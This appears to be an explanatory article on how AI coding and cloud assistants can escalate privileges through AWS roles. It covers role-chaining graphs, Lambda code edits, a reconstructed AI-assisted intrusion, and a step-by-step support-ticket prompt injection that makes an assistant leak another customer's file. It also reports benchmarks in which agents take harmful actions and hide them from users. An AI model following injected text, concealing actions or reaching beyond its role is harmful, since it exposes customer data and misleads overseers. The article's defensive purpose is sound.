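# Privilege escalation through cloud roles by AI coding and cloud assistants

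## Cloud roles and the identities that AI assistants use

AI coding assistants and cloud assistants are programs that use a large language model to write software and operate computing services. Many act directly on cloud accounts, where they read stored files, query databases, start servers and change settings on infrastructure that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Each action requires permission, and an assistant usually gets its permissions through a role, a named set of permissions that approved people and programs can take on temporarily.

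Privilege escalation means gaining the use of permissions that nobody intended a person or program to have. The problem and most of its mechanisms are older than AI assistants. An assistant adds a component whose next action nobody can predict by reading its source code. In a security blog post about agents (assistants that choose and carry out their own steps), AWS advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. The reach of a mistake or an attack therefore depends on the identity behind the assistant's requests.

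### Principals, policies and roles

Identity and access management (IAM) is the part of a cloud platform that controls who may do what. A principal is any identity that can make a request to the cloud. AWS's *IAM roles* lists several kinds: the root user who owns the account, an IAM user set up for one person or program, a role, and an AWS service acting under its own identity.

In each request, a principal asks to take an action on a resource, such as reading one file in a storage bucket. Administrators write permissions policies that define which actions a principal may take on which resources. A narrow policy might allow only reading the files in a single bucket, while a broad one might allow every storage action on every bucket in the account.

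A role has permissions policies, as a user does, but it belongs to no one in particular and has no password or permanent keys. Companies use roles to let a developer work in a second account, to give an outside auditor access, or to run a program without storing a key in its code.

Every role on AWS also has a trust policy, which lists the principals that may assume it. It is easy to confuse with the permissions policy, and incident reports are hard to follow without distinguishing the two. A role with administrator permissions may be hard to assume because its trust policy lists only one tightly controlled service, while much of a company may be able to assume a role with limited permissions if its trust policy lists a whole account and many people there have permission to assume it.

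### How AWS decides on a request

AWS refuses a request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any policy that allows the request (AWS, 2025). The root user is exempt from the default refusal because it starts with full access.

A developer might have one policy that allows all storage actions and another that denies deletion in the production bucket. She can read a production file because the first policy allows it and nothing denies it. She cannot delete the file, even if she is given more policies that allow deletion, because an applicable denial overrides any permission. She also cannot start a server, because no policy allows it. Organisations rely on denials to impose limits across many accounts, and they can also cap what a role may do, whatever its own policies allow.

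AWS evaluates the principal, the action, the resource and conditions such as the network the request came from, but not the reason for the request. If an assistant misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong bucket, AWS treats the request as authorised as long as the assistant's role permits deletion.

### One role assumption, step by step

Role assumption means exchanging one's current identity for temporary credentials that carry a role's permissions. On AWS, the caller sends an AssumeRole request to the Security Token Service, which issues the credentials. For example, a developer might sign in as an IAM user in her company's development account but need to read logs in its production account, where an administrator has created a role called log-reader. The details that follow come from *AssumeRole*, AWS's reference page for the call.

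1. Her software sends the request. It identifies the role and supplies a session name, which will later appear in the logs. It can also specify how long the session should last and attach a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions for that session but never widen them.

2. AWS checks the caller's permission. An administrator of the development account must have given her a policy that allows her to call AssumeRole on log-reader.

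3. AWS checks the trust policy on log-reader, which must list her or her account. The policy can contain further conditions, such as a code from a multi-factor authentication device. For a role that an outside company uses, it can require an external ID, a string that the two companies have agreed on.

4. The Security Token Service returns the temporary credentials: an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token, together with an expiry time. Requests that her software signs with them come from a log-reader session, and AWS evaluates them against that role's permissions. Her own permissions do not add to the role's.

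5. The credentials expire, after one hour by default. She can ask for as little as 15 minutes, or for as much as the role's own maximum, which an administrator sets between one and 12 hours. If she asks for more than the maximum, the call fails.

Within a single account, the developer does not always need to pass both of the checks in steps 2 and 3. She needs no separate permission to make the call if the trust policy lists her directly, but she does if it lists the account as a whole. Between accounts, she always needs both the permission and a trust policy that lists her or her account.

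A principal that holds one role can use it to assume another, which AWS calls role chaining. A chained session lasts at most one hour, even if the second role allows longer sessions. The original credentials stay valid throughout and remain on the developer's machine, so a program that can read both sets can sign a request with either.

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but it protects less against a fast program than against a person. AWS notes in its security blog post that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so even the minimum lifetime of 15 minutes leaves time for a lot of damage.

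On Google Cloud and Azure, a role is a set of permissions that an administrator grants to a principal over some resource. Principals don't assume roles as they do on AWS. Google Cloud's nearest equivalent to assuming a role is service account impersonation, in which a principal obtains short-lived credentials for a service account, an identity meant for programs. Azure creates and maintains managed identities for programs that run on its resources, and administrators give these identities permissions through role assignments.

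| Function | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for a program in the cloud | Execution role | Service account attached to the resource | Managed identity |
| Temporary use of another identity | Role assumption | Service account impersonation | No close equivalent; code on a resource requests tokens for its managed identity |
| Control over who may use the identity | Trust policy and the caller's permissions | Permission to create tokens for the service account | Control of the resource, or permission to attach the identity to one |
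| Control over what the identity may do | Permissions policy | Roles granted to the service account | Role assignments |

### Where an assistant gets its identity

An assistant can reach a cloud account by running commands in a shell, as a developer would, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and services. The program that provides those tools, called an MCP server, needs cloud credentials like any other caller.

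Through either channel, an assistant can carry out instructions that the user never gave. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it, such as on a web page or in a code repository comment, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. If this succeeds, the assistant makes the resulting requests under the identity it is using at the time. That identity comes from the developer's machine, a cloud role, or a signed-in user.

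#### Borrowing the developer's credentials

Coding assistants such as AWS's Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code run on a developer's machine and use the cloud credentials they find there or those the developer specifies in a configuration file. They get the permissions of the user or role that the credentials belong to. According to AWS's post, developers often choose their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. A company may have given a developer those permissions on the understanding that she would think before deleting anything, but the assistant gets them without any such understanding.

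Going through an MCP server does not by itself reduce an assistant's permissions. AWS launched four hosted MCP servers in preview at its re:Invent conference in 2025. The most general of these can call more than 15,000 AWS operations, so in practice the credentials set the limits. In its troubleshooting advice for that server, AWS says a user needs the same permissions as for a direct call. AWS also warns administrators that its older, separate permissions for using the server no longer have any effect. A company that relied on denying those permissions to block assistants will not block them until it rewrites its policy.

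AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* documents the fields in which CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, records who made each request. When an assistant works through the shell, the record contains the developer's user name or role session, just as it would if she had typed the command. When the assistant works through an MCP server that AWS hosts, the record still contains the developer's role, but AWS adds the server's name as the invoking service. In the sample record in AWS's post, a session of the role DeveloperRole reads a stored file, and the MCP server appears as the invoker.

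This marker is useful but does not identify everything an assistant does. AWS classes the requests as data events, which CloudTrail logs only if customers turn that logging on. MCP servers that customers run themselves add no marker unless someone modifies them to. An assistant with both a shell and an MCP server can perform the same operation through either, so a missing marker is not evidence that a person acted.

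#### Running under an execution role

An assistant that runs in the cloud usually has an execution role, the role under which a cloud service runs code or an agent. The service assumes the role and gives the code temporary credentials instead of a developer's keys.

One example is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for hosting agents. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the guide for its starter toolkit, includes a complete execution role. The permissions policy lets the agent fetch its own software image, write logs and performance data, and call language models. The trust policy lets only the AgentCore service assume the role, with conditions that tie each request to the customer's own account. If the agent also needs a customer database, someone has to add that access to this role or to another that the agent can assume. The developer who deploys the agent has a quite different set of permissions,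 which includes creating roles and passing a role to the service.

The execution role's permissions apply no matter who uses the agent. AWS notes in its security post that the runtime's configuration cannot narrow them for a single invocation, although the agent's code can assume a role with a session policy for a particular task. A new employee and a finance director who use the same agent can therefore reach the same data, unless another control restricts each person's access.

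The log records the agent's requests under the execution role and its session name, but by default it does not record the person who typed the question. Administrators can recover part of this information by requiring a source identity, a value that the caller sets when it assumes a role and that persists through chained sessions. If the caller sets this value to the agent's name in every session, the log still does not identify the user.

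#### Acting for a signed-in user

With delegated access, the assistant receives a token that represents a particular user and presents it to the service that holds the data. AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* describes two forms for AgentCore. In the first, the user approves a consent screen, for example to let an assistant see her calendar, and the approval covers only the stated kinds of data. In the second, called on-behalf-of exchange, the user has already signed in to the agent, and AgentCore exchanges her token for a new one that carries both her identity and the agent's and is limited to a single destination. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* announced this second form in April 2026.

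When an agent uses a token that carries the user's identity, the user's permissions apply, within the limits of the token. An AWS guide gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for her benefits summary. The human resources application receives a token with her identity, applies its usual rules and returns only her own records. The guide contrasts this with an agent that signs in with its own credentials and has the same permissions whoever is using it.

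For data inside AWS the arrangement needs more steps. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through a customer database that the sales and finance departments share:

1. The user signs in, and the sign-in service issues a signed token that includes her department.
2. The agent presents this token to the Security Token Service and asks to assume a role that exists for database access.
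3. The Security Token Service verifies the token, copies the department onto the session as a tag and returns credentials that last 15 minutes.
4. The role's permissions policy allows reading only those records whose department matches the tag.

The agent's own execution role has no access to the database. An injected instruction can make the agent request finance records during a sales employee's session, but IAM will deny the request. This is stronger than trusting the agent to filter its results, though it does not separate individuals within a department. The same design is weaker for documents in a searchable knowledge base, where the agent's code applies the department filter because IAM cannot check it. AWS suggests separate knowledge bases for customers who need stricter isolation.

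The information logged depends on the method. CloudTrail can record the user's ID in a dedicated field when a request is made on behalf of someone who signed in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes role sessions that carry such an ID to the services they call, so that those services can authorise the individual. In the department example, the sample code gives every session the same name. The database requests appear under the shared role, but the user's ID appears in the earlier record of the token exchange, so an investigator has to match the two. Services outside AWS keep their own logs.

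### Too broad a role, a stronger role, or another service's role

Accounts of assistants "escalating privileges" in the cloud often conflate three situations that have different causes and fixes. In the simplest, the assistant inherits a role that is too broad. For example, a developer with administrator credentials starts an assistant and asks it to delete temporary files, and the assistant deletes production data that it mistakes for temporary data. One principal made all the requests, and its policies allowed every one. This is privilege escalation only in a loose sense, because the assistant had only the permissions the developer gave it, although these went well beyond what the task required. The fix is to start the assistant with a narrower role, since tightening the trust policy on some other role would not have prevented the deletion.

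An assistant that assumes a stronger role changes principal. It starts with limited permissions, calls AssumeRole and continues with the new role's permissions. It can do this only if the stronger role's trust policy admits it and, in most cases, its own permissions allow the call. Administrators sometimes grant that permission more widely than they realise. AWS warns in its guidance on managing roles that a user whose policy allows AssumeRole on all resources can assume any role, in any account, that trusts the user's account. The log should contain the AssumeRole call, followed by requests under the new role. Administrators can fix the problem by listing the specific roles that a principal may assume and shortening the list of principals in each trust policy.

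An assistant can also get a service to act under a stronger role without holding that role's credentials. For example, it might ask the service to run code or a scheduled job under an execution role with wider permissions than the assistant has. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority this way. On AWS, setting up new work generally requires permission to pass a role to the service, but using something already running under a strong role may require only permission to invoke it or change its code. Investigators will find the assistant's request under one principal and the consequences under another. The fixes are to limit which roles a principal may pass and who may invoke or change the code that runs under them. For instance, the AgentCore toolkit's policy for developers allows them to pass only roles whose names begin with a fixed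 prefix.

Some requests between services avoid this problem. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) describes how a service can pass on the caller's identity and permissions along with its own. When a role called data-reader downloads an encrypted file, the storage service asks the key management service to decrypt it, and the key management service checks whether data-reader may use the key. If data-reader lacks that permission, the download fails. Going through the storage service therefore gives the caller no extra access, whereas a service that uses its own execution role can do things the caller cannot.

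A single incident may involve more than one of these. A developer's role may be too broad because it includes permission to assume other roles, and an assistant that inherits it can then assume a role the developer has never used. Blocking access to the second role would prevent this, but the assistant would still have every other permission in the developer's role.

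## How a weak role can lead to a stronger one

A role's permissions policy covers only what the role can do directly. If those permissions include assuming another role, or changing a program that runs under another role, anyone who holds the first role can use the other role's permissions too. Datadog Security Labs' *Pathfinding Labs* (2026), a collection of deliberately vulnerable AWS environments for practice, includes a storage bucket that only one role has permission to read. A user can assume an initial role, which can assume an intermediate role, which can assume the role with access to the bucket. Someone reviewing each policy on its own would find only that last role with access, but the user and the other two roles can also get to the files.

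The security company SpecterOps, which sells software for finding such chains, argues that the usual checks for overly permissive policies are useful but incomplete. Its *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) says that an attacker cares whether the identity they already control can reach something valuable. This also matters for assistants, because giving an assistant a role also gives it everything that the role can lead to.

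### An account as a graph

Security tools answer this question by modelling an account as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point, or node, is a principal. An arrow, or edge, goes from A to B if A can act as B, either by obtaining B's credentials or by controlling code that runs as B.

Unit 42's *IAM-Deescalate* describes how PMapper, an open-source tool, builds such a graph, and gives an example with five principals. User A can assume role B. Role B can create a new access key for user C or reset C's password, and it can start a virtual server that runs under role D. No edges connect user E to the others. If C and D are administrators, B is one step from administrator access and A is two steps away, although neither has an administrator's permissions.

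A role's reach is the role itself plus every node that someone can get to from it by following the arrows. A program can compute this set in rounds. It starts with only the role, adds every node that an arrow leads to from a node already in the set, and repeats until a round adds nothing new.

A role can eventually use the combined permissions of every node in its reach. These permissions are not all available in a single request, and a denial attached to one role stops applying once the caller acts as another. For example, denying an assistant's role permission to delete a database doesn't protect the database if the assistant can act as a second role without that denial.

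Deciding whether an edge exists is harder than following it, because the answer can depend on several policies. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026), which introduces a free program for collecting this data, stresses that a permission in AWS "is not a property of a principal". The program evaluates the policies before it draws the edges. Tools that read each policy separately can raise false alarms. After Unit 42 added denials that closed known paths, a scanner called Cloudsplaining still flagged 14 of the repaired principals, because it did not combine the denials with the older policies.

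### Four kinds of edge

#### Assuming a role, directly or through a chain

A role assumption edge exists when the trust policy and the caller's permissions together allow the call. Account-wide trust can create edges that nobody intended. SpecterOps points out that a policy that trusts an account can in practice trust every principal in it, including those created after the policy.

In role chaining, each link may look reasonable to the person who approved it. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, model a chain on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. In their account, the attacker controlled a virtual server whose execution role could not read the stored data but could assume a second role that could. Removing either the second role's trust in the first or the first role's permission to assume the second would break the chain.

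#### Editing policies and trust policies

A role can make itself an administrator if it can rewrite its own permissions policy or attach a broader one to itself. A user who can join a more powerful group can do the same. SpecterOps calls permissions like these "administrator access wearing a disguise". Reviewers can miss them because the policy may name only one IAM action and no sensitive data.

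Permission to edit another role's trust policy has a similar effect, because a caller that cannot yet assume the role can add itself to the trusted principals. A caller with permission to create access keys or passwords for other users can act as those users without changing any policy.

Edits complicate the graph because they can add edges while someone is moving through it. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) describes a departmental administrator's role that can manage every role in its department except itself, and has no access to a classified storage bucket that belongs to another department. The administrator can create a new role, give it wide storage permissions, assume it, and then use it to remove the policy that protects the bucket. The denial on the administrator's role doesn't prevent this because it doesn't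 cover the new role. Removing the administrator's permission to write policies for other roles would close this path.

To handle edits, Hu and Khurshid recompute the graph each time a newly gained permission enables another edge. Their method assumes that permissions only accumulate. Shevrin and Margalit object that this is not always true on AWS, where a policy can grant one permission and deny another, so an attacker may have to give up a permission before gaining more. Their program instead searches sequences of actions. It covers such cases but takes longer as the account and the sequence grow.

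#### Passing a role to a new resource

The permission iam:PassRole lets a principal assign an existing role to an AWS service, which then acts with that role's permissions. Developers need iam:PassRole for ordinary work, since a new server or scheduled job often needs an execution role. A developer who can also create the resource and control the code that runs on it can gain the role's permissions. The role's trust policy must list the service, but not necessarily the developer.

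A developer who may pass any role can act as any role that a suitable service can assume. Datadog's catalogue of escalation paths includes one through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's code interpreter, a managed sandbox in which an agent runs code. A company can limit which roles a principal may pass, and it can also keep administrator permissions away from roles that trust general computing services.

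#### Changing code that already runs under another role

AWS Lambda is a service that runs short programs, called functions, when something triggers them. Each function runs with the permissions of its execution role, so a principal that can replace the function's code can make the new code do whatever that role permits. This does not require iam:PassRole, because someone already passed the role when setting up the function. A company that has carefully restricted iam:PassRole may therefore still allow this kind of escalation.

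Permission to update a function's code is not enough by itself to escalate privileges. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) lists three other conditions: the account must contain a function, the function's role must have permissions that the caller lacks, and something must run the function after the change. The caller may have permission to run it, or a schedule or another program may run it regularly. A scanner that checks only the caller's policy cannot detect whether these conditions hold.

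This edge matters especially for coding assistants, because updating functions is part of their job. Removing the permission may make the assistant useless. A company can instead limit the permission to named functions and make sure that none of them runs under a role the assistant should not have.

### A worked example

Suppose a company gives a coding assistant a role called assistant-role, which can read source code, write logs, and update and run one Lambda function that publishes new versions of a website. The function runs under deploy-role, which can change the website's servers. Deploy-role can also assume admin-role, because an engineer once needed administrator permissions to repair a failed release and nobody removed the access afterwards. A human tester has tester-role, which can assume deploy-role directly.

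The graph has three edges:

- assistant-role → deploy-role, by changing the function's code
- tester-role → deploy-role, by role assumption
- deploy-role → admin-role, by role assumption

The computation of the assistant's reach starts with {assistant-role}. The first round adds deploy-role and the second adds admin-role. The third adds nothing, so the reach is {assistant-role, deploy-role, admin-role}. The assistant is two steps from full control of the account, even though its policy does not mention role assumption or administrator permissions.

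Taking deploy-role out of admin-role's trust policy and denying it permission to assume admin-role removes the edge from deploy-role to admin-role. The first round still adds deploy-role, but the second adds nothing, so the assistant can reach two roles rather than three. The table compares this with removing the assistant's edge to deploy-role.

| Starting role | Reach with all three edges | Reach without deploy-role → admin-role | Reach without assistant-role → deploy-role |
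|---|---|---|---|
| assistant-role | assistant-role, deploy-role, admin-role | assistant-role, deploy-role | assistant-role |
| tester-role | tester-role, deploy-role, admin-role | tester-role, deploy-role | tester-role, deploy-role, admin-role |

Removing the edge to admin-role protects the account from both starting points, and from any other principal that later gains access to deploy-role. The assistant can still damage the website, though. Removing the assistant's own edge protects the website from the assistant but leaves the tester two steps from administrator access. If the assistant has to keep editing the function, the company can give the function an execution role with fewer permissions.

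The calculation is correct only if the list of edges is complete. If deploy-role can also edit the trust policy on admin-role, a second edge joins the two roles, and deploy-role can undo the first half of the repair. In Unit 42's example, role B can likewise act as user C by creating a new access key or by setting a new password, so the administrator has to deny both actions.

Shevrin and Margalit tested their program on the pre-production accounts of a large financial institution, which had about 100 accounts averaging around 300 IAM resources each. The security team made 141 requests, each asking which principals could reach a particular target, and 99 of them returned at least one path. About 60% of the paths had a single step, and some of those belonged to principals who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that roughly half of the findings needed fixing. Changing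 one policy was usually enough to close most of the paths to a given target. These results come from one organisation, and the program could find only paths made of actions that its model included.

### The intrusion of 28 November 2025

An intruder followed a path of this kind in a real account on 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, reconstructs the attack from CloudTrail records. According to Brucato and Clark, the attacker was a human using a language model. The attacker did not get any assistant belonging to the victim to act, and a search for Bedrock agents in the account found none in use.

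The attacker started with an IAM user's credentials, which the victim had left in public storage buckets. The buckets held data for AI models, and the victim had probably created the user to automate work with Bedrock, AWS's service for running such models. The user had broad read access across the account and limited access to Bedrock. It could also change the code and settings of Lambda functions.

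About six minutes in, the attacker tried to assume several roles. The timeline lists two failures and three successes. The successes include roles named sysadmin and netadmin, but elsewhere Brucato and Clark describe the attempts on those two roles as unsuccessful. The attacker then turned to an existing Lambda function whose execution role had administrator permissions, and replaced its code to act under that role and create an access key for an administrator user. This took three attempts. The first targeted a user called adminGH, who turned out not to be an administrator.

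The attacker went from stolen credentials to a successful run of the function in eight minutes, and had created an administrator user by the eleventh minute. The intrusion lasted one hour and 51 minutes. In that time the attacker copied secrets and internal data, ran AI models at the victim's expense and briefly rented an expensive server.

The path to administrator access had two edges on the graph. The first ran from the compromised user to the function's execution role, because the user could change the function's code. The second ran from that role to the administrator user, because the role could create a key for that user. Brucato and Clark recommend narrowing execution roles and limiting code updates to specific functions. They also advise customers to keep fixed versions of each function and point production traffic at a chosen version, so that an attacker would have to change both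 the code and the pointer.

Sysdig's count of 19 principals is made up of 14 role sessions and five users. The sessions involved only six roles, so the attacker used 11 distinct roles and users. In some cases the attacker assumed one role only to assume another from it. Spreading the activity across several identities made it harder to trace, and a single overlooked credential would have let the attacker back in.

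The evidence that the attacker used a language model is all indirect. Brucato and Clark point to the speed of the attack and to code with comments and thorough error handling. They also cite attempts to enter accounts outside the victim's organisation, two of which had numbers made of ascending or descending digits, and a script that refers to a nonexistent repository under Anthropic's name. One session was named "claude-session". An experienced attacker with prepared scripts could also work fast and handle errors well, and the caller chooses the session name. The invented repository is harder to explain without a model, though it appeared in a script for training models, not in the code that gained administrator access.

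The logs record calls to AI models in the victim's account, but these began 58 minutes into the attack, too late to have helped with the escalation. OECD's *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the attackers used language models for privilege escalation, but Sysdig's evidence only makes this likely.

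### Catalogues of escalation paths

The method the attacker used had been public for seven years. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation*, which Spencer Gietzen published in 2018, describes 21 methods, including changing the code of an existing Lambda function. It builds on earlier work by Asaf Hecht and colleagues at the security company CyberArk on "shadow admins", users whose permissions effectively make them administrators. A second part of *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* added three methods.

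The security company Bishop Fox tested the original 21 privilege escalation methods and sorted them into five groups in *Escalator to the Cloud*. *Privilege Escalation Findings*, the documentation for the scanner Cloudsplaining, uses the same groups: permissions over other users, permissions over policies, edits to trust policies, iam:PassRole, and the use of other AWS services. In 2021 Seth Art turned the 21 methods into a practice environment called IAM Vulnerable and added ten more, for a total of 31.

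Datadog's Pathfinding.cloud opened in December 2025 with 65 paths. It records the permissions and other conditions that each path requires and which open-source tools detect it. Twenty-seven of the paths (42%) went undetected by every tool that Datadog evaluated. The count grew from 21 to 65 partly because Datadog lists close variants separately. For instance, changing a function that the caller can run and changing one that something else runs count as two paths. The growth also reflects new AWS services, which bring new ways to run code under a role.

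By May 2026 the accompanying Pathfinding Labs had more than 100 practice environments, including multi-step and cross-account paths. Security teams can use them to check whether a scanner finds a known path. These checks are useful because published evaluations disagree. Hu and Khurshid report that PMapper cannot detect paths that involve changing code or taking over another user's credentials, but Unit 42's results show that it detected both a path that changes an existing Lambda function and one that creates an access key for another user. Of the same 31 techniques, PMapper caught 77% according to Unit 42 and 71% according to Hu and Khurshid.

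Hu and Khurshid reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations rather than relying on a list of known attacks. They extracted 219 templates, each describing how one type of principal can gain another's permissions, and their program combines these into longer paths. It found every path in 533 test cases, but they had generated 500 of these with a language model and checked them by hand. Two cases came from real companies and contained paths of at least five steps. PMapper and two other open-source tools missed both. Two companies are too few to estimate how often these tools fail in general, but the result is a reason not to treat a clean scan as evidence that an assistant's role is safe.

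Language models have also begun to add to the catalogues. fwd:cloudsec's *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes a process in which a model proposes paths and an automated test tries each one, because models also propose attacks that do not work. The process has found more than a dozen new paths.

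## How hostile text and configuration files steer an assistant's cloud access

The intruder of November 2025 started with leaked credentials. An outsider without credentials can instead get an assistant that already has a cloud role to read hostile text or a hostile file. Security engineers knew about the underlying problem long before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination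 for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

The compiler had some authority from the user and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Hardy rejects the remedy of checking file names inside the compiler, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare's engineers added a way for programs to choose between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already had that capability.

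Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into something like a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that language models have no such separation. He calls them "inherently confusable" because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a file as a single stream of text, and predict what comes next. Training a model to favour certain instructions, or marking which text is data, makes an attack less likely to work but does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

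Text that an assistant reads can influence every tool the assistant has, including those that make cloud requests, whereas Tymshare's user could misdirect only one output file.

### From a support ticket to an authorised request

Suppose a software company has an assistant that reads support tickets, investigates them and posts replies. It runs under an execution role called ticket-role, which can read application logs and every customer's files in one storage bucket. Anyone with a customer account can submit a ticket.

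1. An outsider submits a ticket about an ordinary fault. It also contains text that poses as an instruction from the company and asks for another customer's file.

2. The assistant reads the ticket. The model now has the company's instructions and the outsider's text in the same stream.

3. The model treats the outsider's text as part of its task. The assistant's software requests the file and signs the request with ticket-role's credentials.

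4. AWS evaluates the request. The principal is ticket-role, the action is reading a file, and the file is in the permitted bucket. A policy allows the request and nothing denies it, so AWS returns the file.

5. The assistant quotes the file in its reply, where the outsider can read it.

A log line can have the same effect. Web applications often log text that visitors enter, and an assistant may read it when an engineer asks about an error.

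IAM correctly allows the request in step 4 because ticket-role has permission to read the file. The outsider never sends a request to AWS, so no policy can refer to them. A forward access session would not help, because it would pass on the assistant's identity, not the outsider's. Short-lived credentials and network restrictions would not block the request, because the genuine assistant sends it from its usual network location during a valid session. The log entry looks the same as the entry for any other file the assistant reads.

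Delegated access reduces the damage but doesn't remove the problem, because the employee who opened the ticket may still have far wider permissions than the outsider. David C recommends a stricter rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. He credits the rule to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the example, the company could give each ticket its own session, limited to the files of the customer who submitted it. The request in step 3 would then fail and leave a denied call in the log. David C notes that failed calls can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Coding assistants are harder to restrict this way because they may read public packages and deploy software in the same session.

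A filter in front of the cloud service is weaker protection than a narrow role. AWS's API MCP Server, which lets assistants run AWS commands in a user's account, includes an optional policy that can block specific operations. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) that if the server failed to load the data for this policy at startup, it kept running and skipped the check. IAM checks the role's permissions on AWS's side, so a failure in the server would not have removed those limits.

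### How often injections succeed

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public competition with several AI developers and government institutes to measure how often such attacks work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 models and 464 participants. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools, 15 with coding agents and eight with agents that operate a graphical interface. In each one, a user had given the agent a harmless task and the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code comment. The participant could read the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took that action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

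Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for graphical interfaces and 2.51% for coding.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the conversation and the tools. For a cloud account, though, the rates are too low because they count only attacks in which the assistant also hid the action, and a deleted database is gone whether or not the assistant mentions it. The more robust models took the harmful action 1% to 3% of the time but often failed to conceal it.

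Some newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Results for one developer's models also vary between tests. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. Another VentureBeat article reports that a tool that adapts its attacks succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards.

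Tests of complete coding assistants have produced higher rates. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), hostile instructions in emails, files and web pages succeeded in 23.3% of 30 cases against OpenAI's Codex and 16.7% against Claude Code. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) includes a task in which the user asks the assistant to set up a development environment and the attacker has altered a configuration file in the repository. The attack succeeded 25.0% of the time against Codex running GPT-5.5 and 5.6% against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The rates rose to 32.5% and 14.3% when the user's request was vague and full of typing errors, so success depends partly on how the user writes the request.

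These experiments do not measure how often assistants are attacked in real use. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) scanned 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to an agent in full. After reviewing the candidates by hand, they counted 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project used, and 19 targeted repositories belonging to six prominent technology companies.

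Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the hidden comments were removed. Removing hidden comments does not stop hostile text in plain view, which the census did not count. It also breaks projects that use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

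A low success rate may still be too high for an assistant that reads many hostile items. If each item succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, all n items fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 100, the chance that every item fails is 0.99^100, or about 36.6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63.4%. This chance passes 50% at the 69th item. If p is 0.1%, it is about 9.5% over 100 items and roughly 63% over 1,000.

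Here n counts only hostile items. At the rate Nakibly and Babo found, an assistant on an obscure project might never read one. But attackers choose their targets, and four of the 43 attacks were on the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant.

Independence is a poor assumption for repeated attacks on the same assistant. Suppose a particular text always works on 1% of assistants and never on the rest. Sending it 100 times to one randomly chosen assistant has a 1% chance of success, not the 63.4% that independent attempts would give. A milder version appears whenever some scenarios are easier to attack than others, because some of the extra attempts go to scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded and others to scenarios where success is unlikely. Calculating the risk from the average success rate, as if attempts were independent, therefore overstates it.

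Published results for Anthropic's models fit this pattern. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions, using figures from Schneier on Security, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
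| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
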